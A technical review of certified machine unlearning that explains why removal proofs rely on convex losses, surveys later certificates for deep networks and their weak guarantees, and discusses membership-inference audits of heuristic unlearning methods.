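# Certified machine unlearning for deep networks: its limits and the memorization that remains

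## What certified removal guarantees and why the proof needs convexity

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. The field grew out of data-protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased, and companies train models on a great deal of that data. Developers of language models have since used the same methods to remove hazardous knowledge. Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical proof that the influence is gone, but most do not, and researchers call those heuristic.

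Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, to lower a loss function, a measure of error added up over all the training examples. Each example influences the parameters, and erasing the raw record afterwards leaves them unchanged. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) treats erasing raw data as the easy part of a deletion request and removing its influence on trained models as the hard part. It cites draft guidance in which Britain's data-protection regulator warned that erasure might require retraining or deleting the model.

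Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, which is to be removed, and a retain set, which stays. Retraining from scratch on the retain set produces a model that never used the forget set, but this is slow and expensive for a large model. Unlearning is still usually judged against retraining, and it has worked if the resulting model looks like one that retraining could have produced.

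Membership inference is a common test for leftover influence. It tries to determine whether a model was trained on a given example. Models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so an unusually low loss on someone's record is evidence that the record was in the training data. The test's true-positive rate is the share of members (examples in the training data) that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

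### The definition and the attacker it covers

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the comparison with retraining into a definition. They called it certified removal; the broader name is certified unlearning. Training in their setting involves random choices, so removal and retraining each produce a probability distribution over possible models. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the dataset, x for the example to remove and M for the removal mechanism. M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every x in it and every set T of possible models,

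P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without x) ∈ T) + δ,

and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Here ε bounds how far the odds of any outcome can shift, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. Retraining meets the definition with both at zero.

T can be any set of models, including the set for which an attacker would conclude that the record was in the training data. The left-hand probability is then the attacker's true-positive rate on unlearned models, and the right-hand probability is the false-positive rate on models trained without the record. The true-positive rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With δ = 0.0001 and a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of removed records at ε = 1, and about 1.1% at ε = 0.1.

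*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) writes the guarantee as a hypothesis test. Swapping the unlearned and retrained models in the inequality gives the other half of the trade-off, a minimum share of removed records that an attacker must miss. That share is e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false-positive rate). At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 50% false positives still misses at least 18% of the removed records. This protection fades quickly as ε grows, and a certificate with a large ε proves very little. At ε = 5, the bound allows an attacker to catch over 99% of removed records with 1% false positives.

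The limit holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or other knowledge of the data, but it covers only the model released after removal. It does not cover an attacker who also kept a copy of the earlier model. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, gave an attacker the parameters of a linear regression before and after exact retraining, along with public samples from the same population. The difference between the two parameter vectors, multiplied by the covariance matrix of the data, is proportional to the deleted record, so the attacker can estimate the covariance from the public samples and recover the record. Before any deletion, membership inference on a comparable regression had done little better than guessing, so in this case the deletion request created the exposure. The attack also works on a linear layer over fixed features.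 Random noise drawn once, at training time, would not obviously help, because it is the same in both models.

Other people's data can leak in a similar way. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. If Alice's value lies above the median of an odd number of values and she withdraws it, the published figure moves to the next value down, which belongs to someone who didn't request a deletion. The paper also constructs a task that an algorithm can solve privately once, but for which a handful of deletions with perfect retraining lets an attacker rebuild almost the whole dataset. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that guarantees proved for requests fixed in advance can fail when people choose their requests after seeing published models. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) concludes that certification by comparison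 with retraining is "fundamentally flawed". That is fair for a service that publishes every version of its model, but the bound still holds for an outsider who sees one model after one removal fixed in advance.

### Differential privacy, and why close is not enough

Guo and colleagues took their notion of indistinguishability from differential privacy, a property of training algorithms. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record in any dataset changes the distribution of its output only slightly, with ε and δ limiting the change as before. Differential privacy therefore suffices for certified removal without any removal step, because the distribution of the trained model is already close to what it would have been without the record.

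Certified removal does not require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbor classifier stores its training examples and labels a new case by the most similar one. It offers almost no privacy, yet deleting a stored example removes it perfectly, with ε = 0. Private training must hide every record in advance, whereas a removal mechanism runs after the record to delete has been specified.

*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) quantifies the difference in accuracy between retraining and the standard private baseline. If m of n training examples may have to be removed from a model with d parameters, retraining adds a penalty of (m/n)² to the expected error, and the private baseline adds a penalty d²/ε² times as large, ignoring constants and factors that depend on the shape of the loss. The paper also proves that no unlearning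 algorithm can be substantially more accurate than retraining until ε is about as large as d. When ε is small enough to protect anyone, the benefit of unlearning over retraining is therefore the computing time it saves.

Parameters very near those of the retrained model can still reveal what was removed, as Guo and colleagues show with a small linear regression. Each of d training examples has a single active feature that no other example shares. The first example has only feature 1 and target 1, the second only feature 2 and target 2, and so on. With a penalty on large weights, training gives feature 7 a non-zero weight if the seventh example is present and a weight of exactly zero if it is absent. An approximate removal that shrinks this weight to 0.001 lands within 0.001 of the retrained model, but anyone who sees the weight still knows that the seventh example was there. This is residual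 memorization, meaning information about the forget set that the unlearned model reveals and a retrained model would not. Hiding it requires adding noise as well as bringing the parameters close to those of the retrained model.

### The removal mechanism, step by step

The mechanism applies to linear models, such as logistic regression, with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Guo and colleagues add a penalty of (λn/2)‖w‖² on the parameters w, which makes the loss curve upward in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum, w*, which training finds.

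Now one example leaves. At w* the slopes contributed by all the examples and the penalty cancel out; without the departing example's share, a slope of −Δ is left over. The mechanism takes one Newton step. It approximates the retain-set loss near w* by a quadratic bowl with the same slope and curvature and jumps to the bottom of that bowl:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records the loss's curvature in every direction. For least-squares regression the loss is itself a quadratic bowl, so the jump lands exactly on the retrained model and ε is zero. For logistic regression the curvature changes along the way and the step misses slightly.

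The size of the miss shows up in the gradient residual, the slope of the retain-set loss at w⁻. In a convex problem with one minimum, a residual of zero means that removal was exact. Guo and colleagues bound it in two moves. The residual comes from the change in curvature over the step, so it is at most γ(n−1) times the squared length of the step, where γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. The step itself cannot be longer than 2C/(λ(n−1)), where C limits the slope any one example can contribute, because the penalty guarantees a curvature of at least λ(n−1) in every direction. (Feature vectors have length at most 1 throughout.) Together these give

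gradient residual ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)).

The direction of even a small residual can reveal information about the removed data. To mask this direction, Guo and colleagues add a random linear term bᵀw to the loss when they first train the model, drawing each entry of b from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model with residual u when the loss includes bᵀw is the exact minimum when b is replaced by b − u. If u is small compared with σ, b and b − u are about equally likely, so an observer who does not know b cannot say with confidence whether the model came from removal or from retraining.

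The noise can cover a total residual of at most σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). The algorithm adds the residual bound for each removal to a running sum. If a removal would push the sum past this limit, the algorithm retrains from scratch with fresh noise.

For logistic regression, γ = 1/4 and C = 1. With n = 10,001, λ = 0.01, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, one removal adds an error of at most 4 × 1/4 × 1² / (0.0001 × 10,000) = 1. The constant c is about 4.4, so the error budget is about 2.3, which allows two removals before a third triggers retraining. Removing two examples together would exceed the budget, because the worst-case error grows with the square of the batch size and comes to about 4. Doubling λ cuts the error bound per removal to a quarter, which allows nine removals, while doubling σ doubles the budget. Both changes eventually reduce accuracy, because a stronger penalty or more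 noise makes the model fit the data less closely.

### What removals cost in practice

The worst-case bound allows only two removals per retraining, too few to be useful, because it assumes the hardest possible example to remove. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the data and the computed update. For distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s in the MNIST dataset, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, so the budget allows correspondingly more removals. The true residual was far smaller still, which leaves room for a tighter analysis.

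Their largest test used LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, with a million training images. At ε = 1, the model could support over 10,000 removals before retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, against 88.6% for an ordinary model that supported none. This five-point loss matters, and it occurs at training time even if no one asks for deletion. Removal was much faster than retraining in all four experiments.

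| Dataset and task | Input to the linear model | Time per removal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | Images of digits | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| LSUN, types of scene | Features from a public image network | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| SST, mood of film reviews | Features from a public language model | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| SVHN, house numbers | Features from a differentially private network | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

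Some training examples are harder to remove than others. When Guo and colleagues ranked MNIST digits by the size of the update needed to remove them, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest updates and typical ones the smallest. Their explanation is that a model tends to memorize the details of outliers. This is a concern for personal data, because the most unusual people's records are also the hardest to remove.

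An attacker can also exploit this. Marchant and colleagues had users make small changes to their own training data, chosen so that removing it later would use up the budget and force a full retraining. The attack leaves the privacy guarantee intact but eliminates the promised saving in computation, which the definition of certified removal does not require.

### Where the proof breaks for deep networks

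A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and Guo and colleagues say in their conclusion that their mechanism does not support such losses. Their proof uses convexity in three steps, each of which fails for a deep network.

A network's loss has many minima, and the gradient is zero at all of them, so a zero gradient residual no longer identifies the retrained model. Suppose that one person's photographs led the original training run into one valley of the loss, and that every run without them ends in another. An unlearning step could reach the bottom of the first valley, where the residual is zero, and an attacker could still tell from the valley that the photographs had been in the training data.

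The Newton step poses a separate problem because it needs the inverse of the Hessian. In the convex case, the penalty guarantees that the inverse exists and is small. In a network, the loss can be flat in some directions, or curve downward and cancel the penalty's contribution. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, examined a trained two-layer image network and found that many Hessian eigenvalues were zero, which means that the loss had no curvature in those directions and the Hessian had no inverse. The two usual repairs are to invert only the non-zero part and to add a small constant to every eigenvalue. Both involve dividing by very small numbers, so an eigenvalue of 0.001 magnifies the slope in its direction a thousandfold. Bui and colleagues report that the resulting updates were often so large that they ruined the model without careful tuning.

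The last and most fundamental failure concerns the noise. The proof uses a bound on the distributions of tilts to bound the distributions of models. This works because a strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum for each tilt, so the value of b − u determines the trained model. With several minima, the same tilt can produce different models, depending on where the optimizer started and which examples it used along the way, including those in the forget set. The distributions of tilts may then be nearly identical while the distributions of models are far apart, so the (ε, δ) bound no longer follows.

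Certificates for networks may still be possible. Pandey and colleagues expect arguments of this type to carry over if removal leaves the minimum in the same valley and the loss is strongly convex inside it, but they say nobody has verified those conditions for transformers, the networks behind current language models, or for simpler multilayer networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, calls non-convexity a key barrier and lists several later attempts to overcome it. One of them, *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), makes the loss artificially convex around the trained parameters.

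Removal is harder to certify for large models, even when the loss is convex. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, studied models with about as many parameters as training examples. In that setting, worst-case bounds like those of Guo and colleagues can become enormous or infinite. Under a pure ε guarantee, Zou and colleagues found one Newton step unreliable even for removing one example, and needed two. Pandey and colleagues replied that the problem was the choice of guarantee. One step suffices under a guarantee suited to Gaussian noise. In their simulations with 500 to 5,000 parameters, the error from unlearning fell steadily as the models grew, whereas it stayed flat with the earlier noise. Both results still assume a convex loss.

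### Which networks the paper does certify

The proof in Guo and colleagues' paper covers linear models, but three of its four experiments used features from neural networks. Later work often classifies the paper under linear models and discusses networks only through its successors, as *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) does. Pandey and colleagues overstate the paper's scope when they cite it as a use of Newton-based unlearning on neural networks, since the Newton step changes only the final linear layer.

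Certified removal is possible in two arrangements. In the first, a network trained on public data (the feature extractor) turns each input into a list of features, and the private data trains only a linear layer on top. The LSUN and film-review experiments used this arrangement. If the public data did not include the forget set, removing the set's influence from the linear layer removes it from the whole system. Otherwise, its influence on the feature extractor remains.

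In the second arrangement, the network learns its features from private data, but with differentially private training. Guo and colleagues prove that the ε of the whole system is the sum of the network's ε and the linear layer's ε, and likewise for δ. They tested this on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with models built to support ten removals. At ε near 0.1, the combined system classified 71.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 22.7% for a network trained privately from end to end. The linear layer needs much less noise than the network, and it can partly correct for the noise in the features.

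This paper does not certify removal for a network trained end to end on private data without differential privacy. An operator could still apply the Newton step to the network's last layer and compute a valid bound for that layer, but this would leave the forget set's influence on every layer below unchanged.

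## Proofs that reach deep networks and what they cost

Certificates for non-convex models now exist, including one that covers any network and any loss. Each limits the distance between the unlearned model and a reference model without relying on the single minimum used in the convex proof. If that distance is at most Δ, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) to every parameter is enough to hide it. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this standard deviation is about 4.8Δ, so a loose limit on the distance requires noise that can ruin the network.

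An operator who plans for deletion before training can avoid the problem. In sharded training, the operator splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions. Deleting one example means retraining one network on a twentieth of the data, and the removal is exact, with ε = 0. The saving disappears when many requests are handled together, because 100 random deletions will usually affect all 20 parts. Each network also learns from less data, which can lower accuracy.

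Differentially private training works for any network too, but its usual guarantee covers one record and weakens as the forget set grows. A model with a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one record has only (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k records. Reaching ε = 1 for 5,000 images therefore takes ε = 0.0002 per image, and the noise required grows at least in proportion to k. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a private classifier on top of a public image network. Accuracy never exceeded 20% in 50 epochs (passes through the data), even though they relaxed ε to 50 and shrank the forget set to 0.5% of the data.

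### Certificates that depend on the shape of the loss

To make Guo and colleagues' Newton step usable on a network, *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* adds a damping constant λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, large enough to make them all positive, and then takes the step:

w̃ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(w*),

where ∇L is the slope of the retain-set loss. Training also keeps the weight vector within length C, so the original and retrained networks can be at most 2C apart. After the step, the distance to the retrained network is at most

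2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λ_min),

where M limits how fast the Hessian can change and λ_min is its smallest eigenvalue. For speed, the method estimates the inverse from samples. This adds a second term, which depends on the smoothness constant L, a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

Unless the loss curves steeply upward in every direction, the bound is larger than 2C, which the length limit already guarantees without any update. In measurements on CIFAR-10, a similar set of photographs in ten classes, the updated network was 26.5 from the retrained one when the update used no damping and 26.2 when λ was 10,000. Damping that heavy leaves the weights almost unchanged, so the undamped update brought the network no closer to the retrained one.

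The constants are also unknown for real networks. The paper acknowledges that finding a practical limit can be intractable. It sets L and M to 1 by hand and λ_min to 0, which assumes there is none of the downward curvature that makes networks difficult. It then picks a noise level that preserves accuracy and calculates the certificate afterwards. The resulting ε is between 100 and 5,000 and δ is between 0.1 and 1, where any procedure satisfies the definition at δ = 1.

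A later correction multiplies part of the sampling term by λ + L. The paper says this change does not affect its conclusions, but its results table still lists a distance bound of 43.8 for λ = 10,000. With the same constants, the corrected formula gives a bound above 2,000 for any network with over 20,000 parameters. The update runs over ten times as fast as retraining, but its certificate offers no meaningful protection.

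Langevin unlearning, which Chien and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds Gaussian noise to every gradient descent step during training, so training settles into a probability distribution over models. After a deletion, the operator continues the noisy steps on the retain set, and the distribution moves toward the one that training without the forget set would have reached. The noise lets the process move between minima, so the proof does not require the loss to have only one.

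It does need L, because the noise level depends on it. It also needs a condition on the final distribution that rules out valleys the process almost never leaves. *Forget Unlearning*, which analyzes similar noisy training, also requires a bounded loss. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that such requirements limit these methods mainly to smooth convex problems such as logistic regression. Many networks have no finite L. For example, the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kink where its slope jumps.

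Rewind-to-Delete uses a saved checkpoint instead. If training took T steps, the operator returns to the network as it was K steps before the end, trains for K steps on the retain set and adds noise. The original version of 2024 computed every gradient over the whole dataset. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extended the proof to the small random batches that developers use in practice. They compare two training runs from the same starting weights, one with the forget set and one without, and bound how far apart the runs drift. For a non-convex loss, the expected distance after rewinding is at most

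(2Gm / nL) × ((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K),

where m of n examples leave, η is the learning rate and G limits the length of the gradient.

This bound grows exponentially with the number of training steps. With G = L = 1, a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps and a forget set of 1%, the bound is about 40 even if the operator rewinds to step 10 and repeats the other 990. For a convex loss, it would be 0.002. The proof for random batches also divides by δ. A guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00002 then requires noise with a standard deviation of about 19 million on each parameter, although retraining from scratch would take only ten more steps than rewinding.

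Mu and Klabjan measured the distance between networks and their retrained counterparts without adding noise. Rewinding moved a small network for hospital data closer to its retrained counterpart, but it hardly changed the distance for a ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters.

### Noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues removed these constants from the proof. Their method works on a network trained in any way:

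1. Clip the weights. If the weight vector is longer than C₀, shrink it to length C₀.
2. Compute a gradient on a batch from the retain set, clip it to length C₁ and take a step with learning rate γ.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T rounds.
4. Fine-tune on the retain set without clipping or noise until accuracy recovers.

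The last stage cannot weaken the guarantee, because it never uses the forget set. The guarantee holds if

σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / ε²T) × (C₀ + C₁γT)².

We can see why by comparing two runs of the method, one starting from the original network and one from a network trained without the forget set. After the first clip, the two weight vectors are at most 2C₀ apart. Each clipped gradient step can push them apart by another 2γC₁, so over T rounds the noise has to hide a gap of at most 2(C₀ + C₁γT). Each round hides an equal share of this gap. The privacy loss from a round grows with the square of its share, so dividing the gap among T rounds cuts the total loss by a factor of T.

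Every bound in this argument comes from clipping, so the loss can have many local minima, kinks or no minimum. The operator chooses C₀ and C₁ and doesn't have to find them.

With C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a single round needs σ of about 10.3, while 100 rounds need about 2.0 each. The total noise is larger over 100 rounds, but training on the retain set can repair some of the damage between rounds. Beyond 100 rounds, the drift from the gradient steps outweighs the benefit of more rounds, and σ rises again. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, can reduce the gap further.

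The reference procedure in this guarantee applies the same clipping, noise and fine-tuning to a network trained without the forget set, so the limits on membership inference hold relative to a procedure that never used that data. Because the reference is not plain retraining, the guarantee does not ensure a network as good as a retrained one. A procedure that set every weight to zero would satisfy it with ε = 0. Mu and Klabjan call this kind of guarantee a weaker form of certified unlearning. Their own proof compares rewinding with ordinary training followed by noise.

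Koloskova and colleagues tested the method at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, with a random 10% of the data as the forget set. Their MNIST network had about 4,000 parameters and their CIFAR-10 network about 20,000. They also tried a variant that clips the whole weight vector after each step instead of clipping the gradient, and a baseline that clips the weights, adds all the noise at once and then fine-tunes.

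| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Retraining | All noise at once | Gradient clipping | Weight clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 epochs | 5 epochs | 4 epochs | 3 epochs |
| 40% | 18 epochs | 12 epochs | 10 epochs | 10 epochs |
| 50% | 30 epochs | 25 epochs | 23 epochs | 24 epochs |

The method saved up to half the training time at low accuracy and about a fifth at 50% accuracy. These classifiers are weak compared with the convolutional network in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, which scored about 83% on the same dataset. Koloskova and colleagues also unlearned a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen public ResNet-18, much as Guo and colleagues had done with a linear layer. On CIFAR-100, this took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, while retraining took 34.

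### What the noise leaves of the network

The guarantee proved by Koloskova and colleagues allows little useful information to survive the noise, although they attribute the time saved to such information. Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that the proof holds for any two starting networks, including one with random weights. If the method turned a trained network into a good unlearned one much faster than retraining, it would do nearly the same for a random network, which would be a faster way to retrain.

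If 95% of networks unlearned at ε = 1 reach some accuracy by a given epoch, at least 86% of networks that start from random weights and go through the same steps must reach it too. The argument assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance, and Dolgova and Stich present it as a tension rather than a strict impossibility.

Under the published settings for the run that Koloskova and colleagues plot in detail, weight decay halves every weight at each noisy step. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of each original weight remains, masked by the added noise. Accuracy drops to almost zero, then overtakes that of retraining within about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. Hyperparameter tuning may explain some of this advantage, since the paper lists different clipping and noise settings for different epoch budgets.

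Larger networks make the problem worse. The formula for σ does not contain the number of parameters, but the method adds noise to every parameter, so the length of the noise vector is about σ times the square root of their number. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method for large models, though the arithmetic here is not theirs. Their plotted run used σ = 0.25 and clipped the weight vector to length 20. With 20,000 parameters, one round of noise at that σ has a length of about 35, which already exceeds the length of the clipped weight vector. With a billion parameters, it would be about 7,900.

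That run was comparatively mild. In 12 of the 17 gradient-clipping settings listed for CIFAR-10, the noise vector added in one round was at least 38 times as long as the clipped weight vector. A looser clip would require more noise, or more weight decay to shrink the weights first.

Dolgova and Stich observed the damage on ViT-Tiny, an image transformer with about 5.5 million parameters. Noisy fine-tuning cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Their remedy divides the parameters into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. With four equal blocks, each round changes a quarter of the parameters, and the noise vector is half as long as it would be if noise were added to all of them at once. Every block still receives noise eventually, and σ is not reduced.

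They also drop the initial clip, which guards against every possible starting network. Instead, they estimate the actual distance between the original and retrained networks from ten pairs of training runs with matched random choices.

Accuracy improved a great deal. With four blocks, ViT-Tiny's accuracy fell to about 42% during unlearning and recovered to 89.9%. A separate test removed one MNIST digit entirely from a 4.36-million-parameter network. The network's test accuracy was then 88%, compared with 14% for noisy fine-tuning without blocks and 89% for retraining.

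The guarantees behind these figures are too weak to offer meaningful protection. A certificate already proves very little at ε = 5, and the ViT-Tiny result has ε = 50, the MNIST result ε = 75 and the ResNet-18 experiments ε = 165,000. The certificate also depends on the estimated distance, and ten pairs of runs cannot prove that the estimate is correct. If the true distance is twice the estimate, the main component of ε quadruples. Blocks reduce the loss of accuracy, but Dolgova and Stich do not show that a network of this size stays accurate under a strong guarantee.

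### Unlearning from the forget set alone

All of these methods use the retain set, either to train on or to estimate the curvature of the loss. Many methods for language models instead use only gradients from the forget set, typically to raise the loss on it. Yu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that no such method can match retraining for every order of training stages. Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text first and on instructions or mathematics later.

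The order of the training stages affects the final weights, and therefore the gradients on the forget set, so the same unlearning procedure follows a different course after each order. A method that uses only the current weights and the forget set cannot correct for this, so it cannot match the retrained model after every order, though it might after one.

Yu and colleagues found the same dependence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models that had gone through the same training stages in different orders behaved differently under identical unlearning. They exclude methods that use the retain set, so the theorem does not rule out noisy fine-tuning or rewinding. It counts against a general certificate for the less compute-intensive methods that use only the forget set, unless those methods also account for the training history.

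## What membership-inference audits find in unlearned networks

A certificate puts an upper limit on ε, and an audit estimates a lower limit. The auditor attacks an unlearned network, counts how often the attack succeeds and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the result. Audits also work for heuristic methods, which have no proof to check.

Recent audits build on the likelihood-ratio attack. The auditor repeatedly trains a network and then applies unlearning, with a given image in the forget set in some runs and absent from the training data in others. Each finished network assigns the image's correct label a probability p, which the auditor converts to the score log(p/(1 − p)). The auditor then fits one bell curve to the scores from runs that unlearned the image and another to the scores from runs that never used it.

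Suppose the curves center on 2 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. If a new network gives the image a score of 2.5, that score is about 2.7 times as likely under the first curve, so the auditor guesses that the network once trained on the image. After perfect unlearning, the curves would be identical, and no score would help the auditor tell whether the network had trained on the image.

Simpler attacks apply one rule to every example, such as flagging any image that the network recognizes with high confidence. Such a rule flags easy images, which every network recognizes, along with memorized ones. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier attacks by whether they use one common rule or a separate test for each example. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes and colleagues,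 2024) was among the papers that brought separate tests to unlearning. The first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also scored forgetting example by example.

An attack's average accuracy can hide badly exposed records. For example, an attacker might face 1,000 deleted records and 1,000 that the network never used, recognize 50 of the deleted ones with certainty, and guess at random on the rest. The attacker would be right only about 51% of the time, but 50 people would have lost the protection they asked for. A better audit reports how many records the attacker can identify with few false alarms, or lets the attacker abstain in doubtful cases.

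### From correct guesses to a bound on ε

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) used the attack to test ε itself. For CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 training images as candidates for deletion and kept another 40,500 as the retain set. In each run, they drew half of the candidates at random, trained a small image network on that half and the retain set, and then unlearned the drawn candidates. The auditor knew the network's starting weights and the order of the training data, but saw only the unlearned network's outputs.

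The auditor used 50 runs to fit the curves, then made guesses in ten new runs. In each of the ten, the auditor labeled the 1,500 most suspicious candidates as deleted and the 1,500 least suspicious as never used, and abstained on the rest. Random guessing would get about 1,500 of the 3,000 labels right.

The retain set is the same whichever half the auditors draw. Certified unlearning with δ = 0 would therefore keep every unlearned network within ε of the same reference, and any two unlearned networks within 2ε of each other. If there are N equally likely ways to split the candidates, the evidence can raise the probability of any one split from 1/N to at most

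e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + N − 1).

With six batches of images, three of them in the training data, there are N = 20 possible splits, and a random guess is right 5% of the time. At ε = 1, the limit on an auditor's success rate is 28%. The chance of naming the correct split in all ten runs is then at most 3 in a million, so ten successes rule out ε = 1. Ten successes become plausible, with a probability of 5%, only when ε reaches about 2.0, which is the audit lower bound. For partly correct guesses, the proof sums the limit over all the splits that match the guesses equally well.

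### What the heuristic methods left behind

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited four unlearning methods that lack a valid certificate. The first only fine-tunes the network on the retain set. The second raises the loss on the forget set (gradient ascent) and then fine-tunes, while the third alternates between ascent and fine-tuning steps. The fourth takes a Newton step using the Hessian and adds noise.

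The CIFAR-100 audits used two forget sets, one random and one drawn from mostly separate classes. The text audits used a network with about 825,000 parameters, trained on the lines of 300 roles from Shakespeare's plays. Their candidates were 400 chunks of text from 33 roles, and the auditor made 100 guesses per run.

| Audit lower bound on ε | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
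|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating steps | 96 to 101 | 0 to 66 | 0.17 to 14.42 |
| Hessian-based step | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

A bound near 80 rules out any meaningful guarantee for the forget set as a whole. The number combines weak evidence from thousands of images, so it does not mean that the odds for each image shift by a factor of e^80. For ascent with a random forget set, Sarmasarkar and colleagues report bounds for several numbers of guesses. The guess accuracies below are calculated from those bounds by inverting the formula.

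| Images guessed per run | Audit lower bound | Implied share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.5 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 80.7 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 90.1 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 79.8 | 66% |
| 4,000 | 66.6 | 63% |

An auditor who must judge nearly every image is right less than two-thirds of the time, but the auditor's 100 most confident guesses are right about 90% of the time. This is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy figures. After fine-tuning, the network correctly classified 59% of the forget set and 53% of the test images, a gap that many evaluators would consider small.

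The Shakespeare values are lower partly because the audits made fewer guesses. With 100 guesses per run, even a perfect auditor would reach a bound of only about 34. The value of 16.06 for fine-tuning implies that about 88% of guesses were correct, which is similar to the accuracy of the most confident guesses on CIFAR-100.

On Shakespeare, however, the auditor did barely better than chance after ascent, and the network predicted text about as well as before. The learning rate for ascent was 50 times the rate used on CIFAR-100, where ascent hardly changed the result of plain fine-tuning. Heuristic unlearning can therefore pass an audit on one dataset, but that is no reason to expect it to pass on another.

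*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* introduced the Hessian-based method, and its proof covers non-convex losses if the damping is strong enough. The audited run used damping of only 0.0005, probably too little to cancel the downward curvature in the loss. Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead describe the certificate as valid only for convex losses, and they attribute the 142.5 to using the method on a network whose loss is not convex.

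The audit shows that the update gives no strong protection, but a bound of 142.5 hardly contradicts the published certificates because they are so weak. More noise hid the forget set but sharply reduced test accuracy. Raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.005 cut the bound to 28.5 and accuracy from 51% to 42%. At 0.01, the bound was 0.20 and accuracy was 19%.

### Why a bound near zero proves little

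Sarmasarkar and colleagues found bounds of about zero at every setting for noisy fine-tuning, which they call model clipping. Two of them, Koloskova and Koyejo, had helped develop the method. The results are consistent with the method's proof, but the bound was also zero when the certified ε was 100,000, a guarantee so weak that it permits almost any leak.

Noise obscures the evidence from single images, so the auditor grouped the candidates into six batches of 750 and compared all 20 possible splits. With this design, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have produced a lower bound on ε of only about 3.2. The audit could therefore have exposed a false claim of ε = 1, but could not have distinguished ε = 10 from ε = 100,000.

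The evidence on rewind-to-delete, which retrains from a saved checkpoint and adds noise, is weaker still. Its bounds were small but generally above zero. To satisfy the proof, the auditors computed each gradient over the whole dataset and trained for only 40 epochs, so the original network classified just 4% of images correctly and had learned little for unlearning to remove.

To see how much of the gap came from weak attacks, Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited simple convex problems, where the auditor could inspect the weights directly. For a linear regression with noise added to its weights and a certified ε of 5, the audit gave a lower bound on ε of 1.45. For a Newton step on a one-parameter problem with the same certified ε, the lower bound was 0.29. A low bound can reflect a conservative proof, a weak attack or both.

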